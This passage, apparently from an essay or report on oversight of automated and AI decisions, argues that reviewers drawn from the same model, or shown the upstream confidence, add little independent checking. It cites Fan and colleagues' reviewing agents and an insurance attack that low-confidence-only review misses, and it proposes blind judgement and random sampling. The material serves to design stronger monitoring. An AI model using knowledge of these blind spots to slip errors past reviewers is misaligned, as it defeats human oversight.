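A third reviewer with the same database would lower this only to 10.1%, and adding more such reviewers would never bring it below 10%. A reviewer who used a different source would lower it more than all of them combined.

Fan and colleagues' reviewing agents had this weakness, because they came from the same model as the agents they reviewed and had no tools. When the agents did not pass on their confidence, adding a reviewer raised accuracy over that of a single agent by 2.3 points in logic and 0.1 points in maths. In the flight simulations, two people watching the same display also missed as many faults as one person watching alone.

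Passing confidence along makes reviewers less independent, because a reviewer who sees "95%" before starting has less reason to look closely. Reviewers can avoid this by recording their own judgement before they see the upstream answer and its probability. Repeating the work takes time, so an organisation might do this only for a sample of cases.

That sample shouldn't consist only of doubtful cases. In the insurance example, the attack raised the number of wrong decisions that took effect automatically from 20 in 800 to 80 in 860. A reviewer who sees only low-confidence cases can't detect this. If she also checked 50 randomly chosen automatic decisions each day, she would expect to find about one error on a normal day and between four and five under attack. A single day's count could mislead her, but the difference would be clear over a week.
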